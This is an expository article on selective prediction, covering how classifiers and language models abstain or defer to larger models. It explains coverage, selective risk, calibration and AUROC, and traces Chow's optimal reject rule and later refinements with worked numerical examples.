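# Selective prediction: when a model should abstain or pass a hard input to a larger model

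## What it means for a model to abstain or defer

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model answer some inputs and withhold its answer on others, depending on how likely the answer is to be correct. With each answer, the model produces a numerical confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The operator sets a threshold, and the system returns answers that score at or above it. Otherwise, the system gives no answer, hands the input to a person, or passes it to a larger and more expensive model.

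The idea of letting a model abstain goes back to the 1950s, and researchers still use the definitions from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They had in mind fields such as medical diagnosis, where a very low error rate can be essential and a classifier that must answer every case may be unable to reach it. In these fields, a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one. The newer reason to let a model abstain or defer is to save money. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, explain that a company running only one model either wastes resources on easy queries, if the model is large, or fails on hard ones, if it is small.

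### Where the confidence score comes from

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. It computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called the softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers with the first label, and that label's softmax probability, 0.67, is the usual confidence score. The three numbers sum to one, as probabilities should, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 0.67 equals the posterior probability, meaning the true probability of that label given the input.

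*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a family of models that choose among listed options. A customer's parcel has arrived damaged, with two photos attached, and the model assigns 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalation and 0.04 to asking for more information. An operator with a threshold of 0.6 issues the refund, while one with a threshold of 0.7 passes the case to a person.

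A language model is also mechanically a classifier, but it runs many times per answer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Qwen3.8-27B, the language model Allahyar and colleagues started from, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. The softmax of the scores is the next-token distribution. The system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process gives a probability for each token in a written answer, but not for the answer as a whole. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that for open-ended text it is unclear what should count as "the prediction", let alone its confidence.

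### Abstaining, deferring and routing

A system abstains when it gives no answer or says that it does not know. It defers when it passes an input to a stronger model after a smaller one has processed it. A cascade is a series of models, ordered from cheapest to most expensive to run, in which each model either answers or defers to the next. A router uses the query to choose which model will answer before any of them has answered. Moslem and Kelleher observe that production systems often combine routing with cascades.

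A router chooses a model before either one answers, so when it sends a query to the large model, it never runs the small one, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out. A cascade runs the small model on every query, and runs it several times if computing the confidence score takes several sampled answers. With this extra computation, the cascade can base its decision on an actual answer and its score, while a router usually has only the question.

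An operator can impose abstention by applying a threshold to whatever score the model produces, or the model can learn to abstain from training examples that have "I don't know" as their target output. GLiDE supports both. On knowledge questions, Allahyar and colleagues trained it to pick "I don't know" where its confidence had been low before that stage of training, and an application can still reject any other answer that scores below a threshold. The operator can move the threshold at any time without changing the model. Changing how often the model picks "I don't know" generally takes more training, or at least different instructions.

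Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, argues for learned abstention. The model outputs YES, NO or TBD. Because TBD is a label in the training data, ambiguous examples shape what the model learns, which they cannot do when a threshold is simply applied afterwards to a yes/no classifier. This model also uses thresholds set by the operator, and outputs TBD if no label reaches its required probability. TBD was the hardest label to get right. On 44,597 test cases, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious uses of a label, was 0.80 for TBD, 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO.

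Sometimes "cannot be determined" is the correct answer rather than an abstention. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, and in 150 of them, a fifth, the reference verdict was a form of "indeterminate". An agent that gave this verdict in those cases was correct, and the system could accept it without review if the agent's confidence was high.

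Models vary greatly in how well they learn to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions whose index penalises wrong answers and rewards abstaining when unsure. A model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. When the benchmark appeared, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard page, *All evaluations*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. It gives the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, presumably because the model declines most questions. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the model answered.

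### Coverage and selective risk

Hence two numbers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that it answers. For $N$ inputs with confidence scores $s_i$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}$$

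El-Yaniv and Wiener define both as averages over the whole population of inputs, which nobody gets to observe, so in practice one counts on a labelled sample. Here is an invented one, with ten inputs sorted by confidence:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
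| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

With no threshold the model answers everything and gets 30% wrong. Three thresholds give three other operating points:

| Threshold | Inputs answered | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.40 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22.2% |

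The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. Risk usually rises with coverage, but it can dip. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 admits five inputs with one error (20%), and lowering it to 0.60 adds two right answers, which reduces the risk to 14%. The curve is commonly summarized by the area under it (AURC), which *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes as the average error when one keeps answers in order of confidence. The AURC for the ten inputs is 0.128. A score that ranked all seven right answers first would achieve 0.065, and a random order would average 0.30.

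El-Yaniv and Wiener wanted operators to be able to choose an error rate, say 2%, and get the highest coverage compatible with it. In the example, that coverage is 40%. On real data, Allahyar and colleagues report that GLiDE V1.2 has a risk of 18.5% when it answers everything, 5.0% at a threshold of 0.8 (coverage 67.9%) and 2.6% at 0.9 (coverage 56.0%). This is a good trade for many uses, but selective risk does not count the correct answers that are withheld. At 0.8 the system withholds 32.1% of its answers, and based on the same figures, slightly more than half of those were correct.

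### The deferral curve

If a larger model takes over the withheld inputs, the system answers every input, so the deferral rate, the share of inputs passed to the larger model, replaces coverage as the quantity that varies. The deferral curve plots the accuracy of the whole system against the deferral rate. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) draws this curve by sorting the inputs by score and deferring the lowest $k$, for each $k$ in turn. The baseline is random deferral, whose curve is on average a straight line from the small model's accuracy to the large model's.

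Suppose a larger model gets nine of the ten inputs right and misses only input 3. With a threshold of 0.60, the small model keeps seven inputs and gets six right, and the large model gets the other three right. The system scores 90%, the same as the large model, while calling it on 30% of inputs. Deferring three inputs at random would average 76%. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr et al., 2025) uses a small model that needs 20% of the large one's computation. At that ratio, the cascade here would use 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 times the computation of the large model alone. Deferring every input would use 1.2 times as much, because both models would run on every input.

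Deferring more inputs can also lower accuracy. In the example, the system reaches 100% accuracy when it defers six or seven inputs but drops back to 90% at eight, because the eighth is input 3, which only the large model gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured such drops in cascades that, unusually, begin with the strongest model. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of items and eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, every tested amount of deferral lowered accuracy.

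### Calibration and ranking quality

Both curves depend on the confidence score, and a score can be good in two quite different ways. One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers: of the answers scored near 0.8, about 80% should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

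$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Ten bins are usual, but two are enough for ten inputs. The eight scores above 0.5 average 0.80, and six of those answers are right (0.75). The two scores below 0.5 average 0.40, and one of those answers is right (0.50). The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, which is fairly good.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the other virtue, ranking quality. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The example has seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. Four correct answers score higher than the error at 0.80, six score higher than the one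 at 0.54, and all seven score higher than the one at 0.33, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

If every score is halved, the scores run from 0.49 down to 0.165 and average 0.36, while the model is still right 70% of the time, so the ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.34. The order of the scores has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.81 and every earlier trade-off is still available. Thresholds of 0.425, 0.30 and 0.20 reproduce the three operating points exactly. But the scores no longer approximate the probability that an answer is correct, and an operator who leaves the threshold at 0.60 gets a system that answers nothing, because no score is that high.

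The reverse failure is worse. If all ten inputs get a score of 0.70, the ECE is zero because the model is right 70% of the time, but the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is 0.5 when ties count as half a win, as in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), and the operator can only answer all of the inputs or none of them. This is why recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does little for abstention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about real classifiers in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

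Confidence scores that rank a model's answers better can reduce the number of cases people have to review. In the audits that Chatrath and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet's stated confidence ranked its answers better (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60). To meet a 76% reliability target on held-out cases, the Sonnet system sent 29.6% of cases to a human reviewer and the GPT-5.4 system sent 39.2%. These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which nobody measured. They also depend on how many distinct confidence values a model uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to review.

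## The optimal reject rule and where it came from

The threshold rule comes from work on machines that read cheques and other business documents. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation, an American maker of office machines, worked out when such a machine should abstain from reading a character, which Chow called "rejecting". A rejected document might go through the machine again or to a person. Agrawala (1977) reprinted the paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, and Chow's 1970 sequel, written at IBM, in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

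The documents carried digits and a few symbols in magnetic ink. The machine magnetised each character, a read head turned it into an electrical signal, and a delay line held samples of that signal so that the circuit could use them all at once. In a simple design, the circuit computed one weighted sum of the samples for each possible character and chose the character with the highest sum. This would always be right with perfect printing and noiseless electronics. Because real ink smudges, a designer might have the circuit reject a character whenever the second-highest sum came too close to the highest. Chow pointed out that this was only one possible design, and gave two examples of noise for which it was not the best.

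To find the best reject rule, Chow used statistical decision theory, which assigns a loss to every outcome and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. A correct reading has the smallest loss, a rejection has a larger one and a misreading has the largest. Chow expected misreadings to be far worse than rejections because nobody notices them at the time. Some misreadings may also be worse than others. Taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine, presumably because an asterisk looks out of place in a sum of money.

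### Deriving the rule

The expected cost of a decision depends on the posterior probability of each character. Bayes' formula gives it for a signal $x$ and a character $k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(k)\,p(x \mid k)}{\sum_l P(l)\,p(x \mid l)}$$

Here $P(k)$ is how often character $k$ occurs, and $p(x \mid k)$ is how likely the signal $x$ is when that character is on the paper. Chow assumed the designer knows both.

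Now let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and a rejection $c$. If the system answers $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$, and since an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the label with the highest posterior probability. Call that probability $m(x)$. Answering costs $1 - m(x)$ on average and rejecting costs $c$ whatever the character is, so the system should reject when $1 - m(x) > c$, which is the same as

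$$m(x) < 1 - c$$

Suppose a smudged character is a 3 with probability 0.85, an 8 with probability 0.10 and a 5 with probability 0.05. Answering "3" has an expected loss of 0.15, so the system should answer if the loss for rejecting is 0.2 and reject if it is 0.1. When $m(x)$ is exactly $1 - c$, answering and rejecting have the same expected loss. Because the rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input, no other rule can have a lower average loss.

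With general costs $W_c$ for a correct answer, $W_r$ for a rejection and $W_e$ for an error, answering costs $W_c\,m(x) + W_e\,(1 - m(x))$ on average. Comparing this with $W_r$ and rearranging gives the same rule with a rescaled cost. The system rejects when

$$1 - m(x) > t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

Suppose a bank pays 1 cent to process a correctly read cheque, 26 cents for a clerk's attention, and 501 cents to trace and fix a misread amount. Then $t$ = (26 − 1)/(501 − 1) = 0.05, so the machine should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. Only the ratio of the two differences matters, so doubling every cost would leave the threshold unchanged.

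The single threshold depends on all errors having the same loss. Otherwise, two signals with a highest posterior of 0.9 can require different decisions, because the remaining 0.1 may fall on a high-loss error in one of them. Chow's general machine of 1957 also handles unequal losses. It has one channel for each character and one for rejection. Each channel computes the expected loss of its decision, and the machine chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss.

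With two classes, a system never has a reason to reject if a rejection costs 0.5 or more. The posterior probabilities add up to one, so the higher of them is at least 0.5 and the expected cost of answering is at most 0.5. Combes and Ferrie (2018), who apply Chow's rule to quantum measurements in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, observe that in this range one can pick one of the two hypotheses at random instead of rejecting. With $n$ classes the limit rises to $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.9 for the ten digits. If rejections cost nothing, a system that rejects everything has the lowest possible cost. Combes and Ferrie warn that anyone who doesn't specify the cost of discarding data may reach this conclusion.

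The decision to reject depends only on whether the highest posterior exceeds $1 - c$, not on its exact value. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out that with $c = 0.2$, the decision is the same whether the highest posterior is 0.88 or 0.96, and they build a method on this. For each label, they train a yes/no classifier with unequal error costs, chosen so that the ideal classifier outputs yes exactly when the label's posterior exceeds $1 - c$. For $c$ below 0.5, at most one ideal classifier can output yes, and if none does, the system rejects. This avoids estimating probabilities, but $c$ is part of the training objective, so changing it generally requires retraining.

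### What each rejection buys

Operators often find it easier to think in rates than in costs. The sequel in Agrawala, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), studies the reject rate $R$, which is one minus coverage, and the error rate $E$. Chow counts errors as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones, so $E$ is smaller than the selective risk, which equals $E/(1-R)$. Both rates depend on Chow's rejection threshold $t$, the highest chance of error at which the system still answers. The matching threshold on the confidence score is $1 - t$.

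Suppose the operator lowers $t$ very slightly. The inputs that the system now rejects, and answered before, all have a chance of error of almost exactly $t$. A hundred new rejections therefore remove about $100t$ errors, and the other $100(1-t)$ are correct answers that the system gives up. In the limit of small steps,

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t$$

The slope of the error rate against the reject rate is $-t$, where $t$ is the rejection threshold. Removing one error therefore takes two rejections at $t = 0.5$, five at $t = 0.2$, and twenty at $t = 0.05$. Parascript, a vendor of recognition software, describes this tradeoff to customers as a ratio of one error to $N$ rejects, and puts $N$ between 2 and 10 in many applications. By Chow's relation, those customers are using values of $t$ between 0.5 and 0.1.

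Suppose, for example, that the chance of error, $1 - m(x)$, is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 over the inputs. A system with $t = 0.2$ answers the inputs whose chance of error is below 0.2, which are 40% of the total. The chance of error for these inputs is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so on average 10% of the answers are wrong. If the system answered every input, 25% would be wrong.

| Rejection threshold $t$ | Confidence threshold $1-t$ | Reject rate $R$ | Coverage | Error rate $E$ (of all inputs) | Selective risk |
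|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 60% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 20% | 1% | 5% |

Rejecting the first fifth of the inputs removes nine percentage points of error, and rejecting the fourth fifth removes three. Chow remarked that this pattern matches practical experience, in which removing the last few errors takes an excessive number of rejections. The selective risk also stays below $t$ in every row. This always holds for the optimal rule, since no answered input has a chance of error above $t$.

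One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose signals follow bell curves of equal width. The optimal system rejects a band of signals around the midpoint between the two curves, and the band widens as $t$ falls. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give an error rate of 15.9% without rejection. With $t = 0.2$, the system rejects 33% of inputs and answers 4.5% of all inputs wrongly, which is 6.8% of those it answers.

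The slope relation also works in the other direction. Adding up the errors that each small increase in $t$ lets in gives

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t t'\,dR(t')$$

In the table, raising $t$ from 0 to 0.1 admits 20% of the inputs with an average chance of error of 0.05, which adds one point to $E$. Raising it to 0.2 admits another 20% at an average of 0.15, which adds three points. So anyone who knows the reject rate at each threshold can calculate the error rate without checking any answers. Chow valued this because finding errors takes human inspection, while the machine can count its own rejections. The calculation depends on accurate posterior probabilities, so Chow also used it to test the designer's assumptions. If the trade-off curve computed from them differs from the one measured on labelled data, the assumptions need revising.

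The error rate without rejection also limits how much the system can reject. The system would have answered each rejected input wrongly with a probability of at least $t$, so the rejected inputs contribute at least $tR$ to that error rate. The reject rate $R$ is therefore at most the error rate without rejection divided by $t$. Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived this bound for two classes in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. For a machine that misreads 1% of characters and uses $t = 0.1$, at most 10% of its input can go to the clerks.

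### Limiting the error rate instead of pricing it

Chow's rule requires a number for how bad a rejection is compared with an error, and often nobody can supply one. In a clinic, an error might harm a patient's health and a rejection might take ten minutes of a doctor's time, and there is no obvious way to measure both on the same scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating the problem. Chow's minimises the total loss from errors and rejections. The second, from Pietraszek (2005), maximises coverage subject to a limit on selective risk. The third minimises selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the third, although in 1957 Chow had already looked for the fewest errors at a given reject rate, which is nearly the same problem.

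They proved that all three problems have the same kind of solution. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected cost and accepts it if that cost, called the conditional risk, is below a threshold. When every error costs 1, the conditional risk is the chance of error, $1 - m(x)$. The problems differ only in how to find the threshold. In Chow's version it equals the cost of a rejection, while in the other two it depends on how the risk is distributed over the inputs, so in practice the operator has to estimate it from data.

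A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all answered inputs, so the threshold on each input's chance of error can be higher than the limit. Suppose the operator of the system in the table wants at most 10% of answers to be wrong. Rejecting every input whose chance of error exceeds 10% would meet the limit, but the system would answer only 20% of inputs, with a selective risk of 5%. The best threshold is 20%, which doubles the coverage to 40% because the safest answers offset those with more than a 10% chance of error. Franc and colleagues show that the optimal threshold is never below the target risk.

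Sometimes no threshold hits the target exactly. Another of Chow's examples has two equally common classes, one with signals spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 2.5. Signals between 0.5 and 1 could come from either class, and all have the same one-in-three chance of error. A threshold can only accept all of these signals, for an error rate of 12.5% and no rejections, or reject them all, for no errors and a reject rate of 37.5%. To achieve rates in between, the system has to accept a random share of the tied inputs. The general solution of Franc and colleagues includes this random choice at the threshold. When the risk varies continuously from input to input, ties have probability zero and the random choice isn't needed.

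Their result also covers a fixed classifier that is not the best possible one. The best way to decide which of its answers to accept is still to set a threshold on its conditional risk. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order can replace the risk, as long as the threshold is adjusted to match. This is the formal reason ranking quality matters more than calibration for abstention.

Franc and colleagues suggest two ways to learn such a score from labelled examples: train a second model to predict the cost of the classifier's answer, or train the score to minimise a particular loss. For each wrong answer, this loss counts the inputs whose scores are at least as uncertain as its own, then divides the total by the square of the number of inputs. A wrong answer therefore adds little if the score ranks it among the most uncertain. When no scores are tied, the loss lies between half the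 area under the risk-coverage curve and the full area. For the ten inputs in the previous section, the wrong answers in fifth, eighth and tenth place contribute 6, 3 and 1, so the loss is 10/100 = 0.10, against an area of 0.128. Unlike the area, the loss has a smooth approximation that standard training methods can minimise, and the resulting scores consistently beat common baselines in Franc and colleagues' experiments.

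### Abstaining when the labels have no noise

In Chow's setting, the designer knows the probabilities, and errors happen because the same signal can come from two different characters. El-Yaniv and Wiener instead studied a noise-free case, where some rule in a known set of candidates labels every input correctly. The learner is uncertain only because it hasn't seen enough examples to identify that rule.

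They asked how much a learner can answer if it must never be wrong. The strategy they analyse keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all of them agree. The true rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer is always correct. Suppose the true rule is a whole-number cut-off between 0 and 100, with inputs at or above it positive. If the highest negative example is 37 and the lowest positive one is 45, every cut-off from 38 to 45 fits the data. The learner answers for inputs up to 37 and from 45 upwards, and rejects those from 38 to 44.

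El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with guaranteed zero error can answer more inputs. For a finite set of $|F|$ candidate rules and $m$ training examples, they also proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\,O\!\left(|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The guaranteed limit on the rejected share thus shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and twice as many examples halve it.

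With infinitely many candidate rules, the guarantee does not always hold. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs on which any learner that ensures zero error has to reject everything. Other distributions, such as a finite mixture of bell curves, do allow a coverage guarantee. The strategy is practical for linear classifiers because the learner doesn't have to list the rules. It adds the new input to the training data, once as a positive and once as a negative example, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the classes. If a line can do so both times, two rules that fit the training data classify the input differently, so the learner rejects it.

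This strategy does not put a threshold on a confidence score, so Chow's rule is not the only optimal form of abstention. It resembles a machine described in the 1957 paper that never errs because it accepts a signal only when exactly one character could have produced it. Both work only if there are no stray cases. A single wrong label in the training data can eliminate the true rule, after which unanimous answers may be wrong. Most real data contain wrong labels, so the result has limited direct use.

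### When the posterior probabilities are wrong

Chow's proof requires the exact posterior probability of every label for every input. Chow conceded in the 1957 paper that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to get, and described in the 1970 paper how designers fill the gaps with intuition. In practice, a system estimates the probabilities and applies the threshold to those estimates.

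*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) examines the case where a classifier's probability estimates are wrong. In its illustration, two classes overlap. The estimates are accurate where the classes are far apart, but in the overlap, where rejection matters, the estimate for the first class is too high and the estimate for the second is too low. With a single threshold, the system accepts some inputs of the first class that it should reject and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse, so no single threshold gives the optimal set of rejections.

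Their remedy is one threshold per class. As an invented example, suppose the system should stop answering when the true posterior falls below 0.8, and at that point its estimate is 0.85 for the first class and 0.75 for the second. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.75 then restore exactly the decisions that Chow's rule would make with the true probabilities. Fumera and colleagues state that, for any reject rate, some set of class thresholds gives an accuracy at least as high as the single threshold does. This is because an operator can always set all the class thresholds to the same value. The example shows how separate thresholds can do strictly better.

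The algorithm of Fumera and colleagues searches for good thresholds, starting with values so low that the system rejects nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when it can't improve accuracy further without exceeding the allowed reject rate. The search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

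They tested it on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 10,944 pixels from five classes: sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. Each pixel had 15 measurements from optical and radar sensors. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network on 5,124 pixels and compared the two reject rules on the other 5,820, at reject rates up to 20%. The class thresholds gave more accurate answers with both classifiers. But the researchers chose the thresholds for both rules on the same test pixels they used for the comparison. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a particular sample better than one can, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage would remain on new images.

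Class thresholds can only correct errors that affect a whole class in a similar way. Franc and colleagues describe these as errors that keep inputs with the same label in the right order but disturb the order between labels. If the estimates also misorder inputs that get the same label, a riskier answer can score higher than a safer one, and any threshold that accepts the safer answer also accepts the riskier one. Fixing this requires a better score, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that probability estimates can be unreliable when the model is very flexible, as deep neural networks are.

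## Why thresholds on classifier confidence fall short

Applications of Chow's rule to neural networks usually replace the true posterior probability with the network's highest softmax probability. Training gives only weak reason to expect the two to match. It rewards the network for assigning higher probabilities to the correct labels of training examples, and a network that already classifies every example correctly can still increase those probabilities by making its raw scores larger. Doubling the scores 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the highest probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the answer. The network then tends to be just as confident on new inputs, where it makes more mistakes. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), who compared methods for correcting such probabilities in nearly 2,000 experiments, still describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated.

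Work on abstention in deep networks began in earnest with *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). They took a trained network and chose a confidence threshold that keeps its error rate below a user-set limit with high probability. They tested this on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. Their *SelectiveNet* (2019) instead learns when to abstain while it learns to classify. One output predicts the label, another produces a selection score $g(x)$, and a third helps the network learn useful features. The system answers only if $g(x)$ exceeds 0.5. Feng et al. (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, found that this score was a poor guide and got consistently better results by selecting on the classifier's own label scores.

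### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare real confidence scores with an imaginary one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy without abstention is $a$, the perfect score gives this accuracy on the answered inputs at coverage $c$:

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

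With a perfect confidence score, the system would answer only inputs it gets right up to coverage $a$, and every answer beyond that would be wrong. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound, and the selective-classification gap is the difference between this bound and the accuracy the real score achieves.

The ten-input example from the first section has $a = 0.7$. At 80% coverage the bound is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%. The model gets six of its eight most confident answers right, which is 75%, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points. At full coverage the gap is always zero. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap in the example is 0.063, which is the model's AURC of 0.128 minus the 0.065 that a perfect order would give. Rabanser and Papernot use this average, the gap area, to compare scores.

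If some inputs are ambiguous, no system can reach the bound. The system in the previous section, whose chances of error were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, applies Chow's rule to exact posterior probabilities. Its accuracy is 75% without rejection and 90% at 40% coverage. The bound at that coverage is 100%, so the system falls ten points short even though no score could order the inputs better.

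### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot show that five terms together limit how large the gap can be:

$$\text{gap} \le \text{label noise} + \text{limited capacity} + \text{ranking error} + \text{finite data} + \text{practical imperfections}$$

The label-noise term is the average chance that even the best possible classifier would get an answered input wrong. To see its effect in a language model, Rabanser and Papernot ran Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, using the softmax probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The gap area was 0.107 on the whole exam, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. They sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are clear but hard.

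The capacity term is the accuracy the classifier loses on answered inputs compared with the best possible classifier. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma to the 12-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on MMLU from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the gap area from 0.107 to 0.082. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gap area fell from 0.114 to 0.091.

The larger model had a smaller gap area because it made fewer mistakes, and it ranked its answers about as well as the smaller model did. Ranking answers at random gives a gap area of $-a \ln a$ at accuracy $a$, which is 0.31 for the smaller model on MMLU and 0.22 for the larger one. The measured gap was 35% of the random-order gap for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge it was 35% for both.

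Ranking error is the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong inputs to answer. Suppose accuracy is 92% on the 80% of inputs that the classifier is most likely to get right, but 88% on the 80% with the highest confidence scores. The ranking error at 80% coverage is then four points.

The finite-data term shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Similarly, when an operator chooses the threshold on $m$ examples, the coverage on new inputs typically misses the target $c$ by about $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$. For a target of 80%, that is 4 percentage points with 100 examples and 1.3 with 1,000.

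The two main practical imperfections are that training may not find the network's best parameters and that inputs after deployment may differ from the training data.

The inequality is useful as a checklist, but it can't give each source's exact share of the gap. Every error on an answered input comes either from noise or from the classifier falling short of the best possible one, so the noise and capacity terms already add up to the whole selective risk. Bad ranking increases the number of these same errors among the answered inputs. This reasoning follows Rabanser and Papernot's verbal description of the capacity term, not their formula. The formula, which assumes the labels 0 and 1, takes the difference between the chance of a correct answer and the chance of label 1. Taken literally, it penalises a classifier for correctly answering 0 when the label is certain to be 0.

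### What recalibration can change

Any recalibration that keeps the inputs in the same order leaves every trade-off available, as halving every score did in the first section's example. Such a recalibration cannot reduce the gap, but it can help an operator who derives the threshold from costs, because Chow's rule assumes that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right.

Some recalibration methods make selection worse. Histogram binning sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. With the two bins from the earlier ECE calculation, eight of the ten inputs get a score of 0.75 and the other two get 0.50. The calibration error on this sample drops from 0.06 to zero, but the operator can now choose only between 80% and 100% coverage, and loses the threshold that gave four answers and no errors. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason,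 and cite measurements by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which binning consistently lowered AUROC.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, divides all the raw scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. It never changes which label comes out on top. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the order of the inputs stays the same too. With three or more labels it can change, as in this example from Rabanser and Papernot:

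| Input | Raw scores | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the top label's lead over its closest rival. B's lead over that rival is small, so B ranks below A. At a high temperature, the leads over all the rivals matter, and B overtakes A because its top label is far ahead of its third label.

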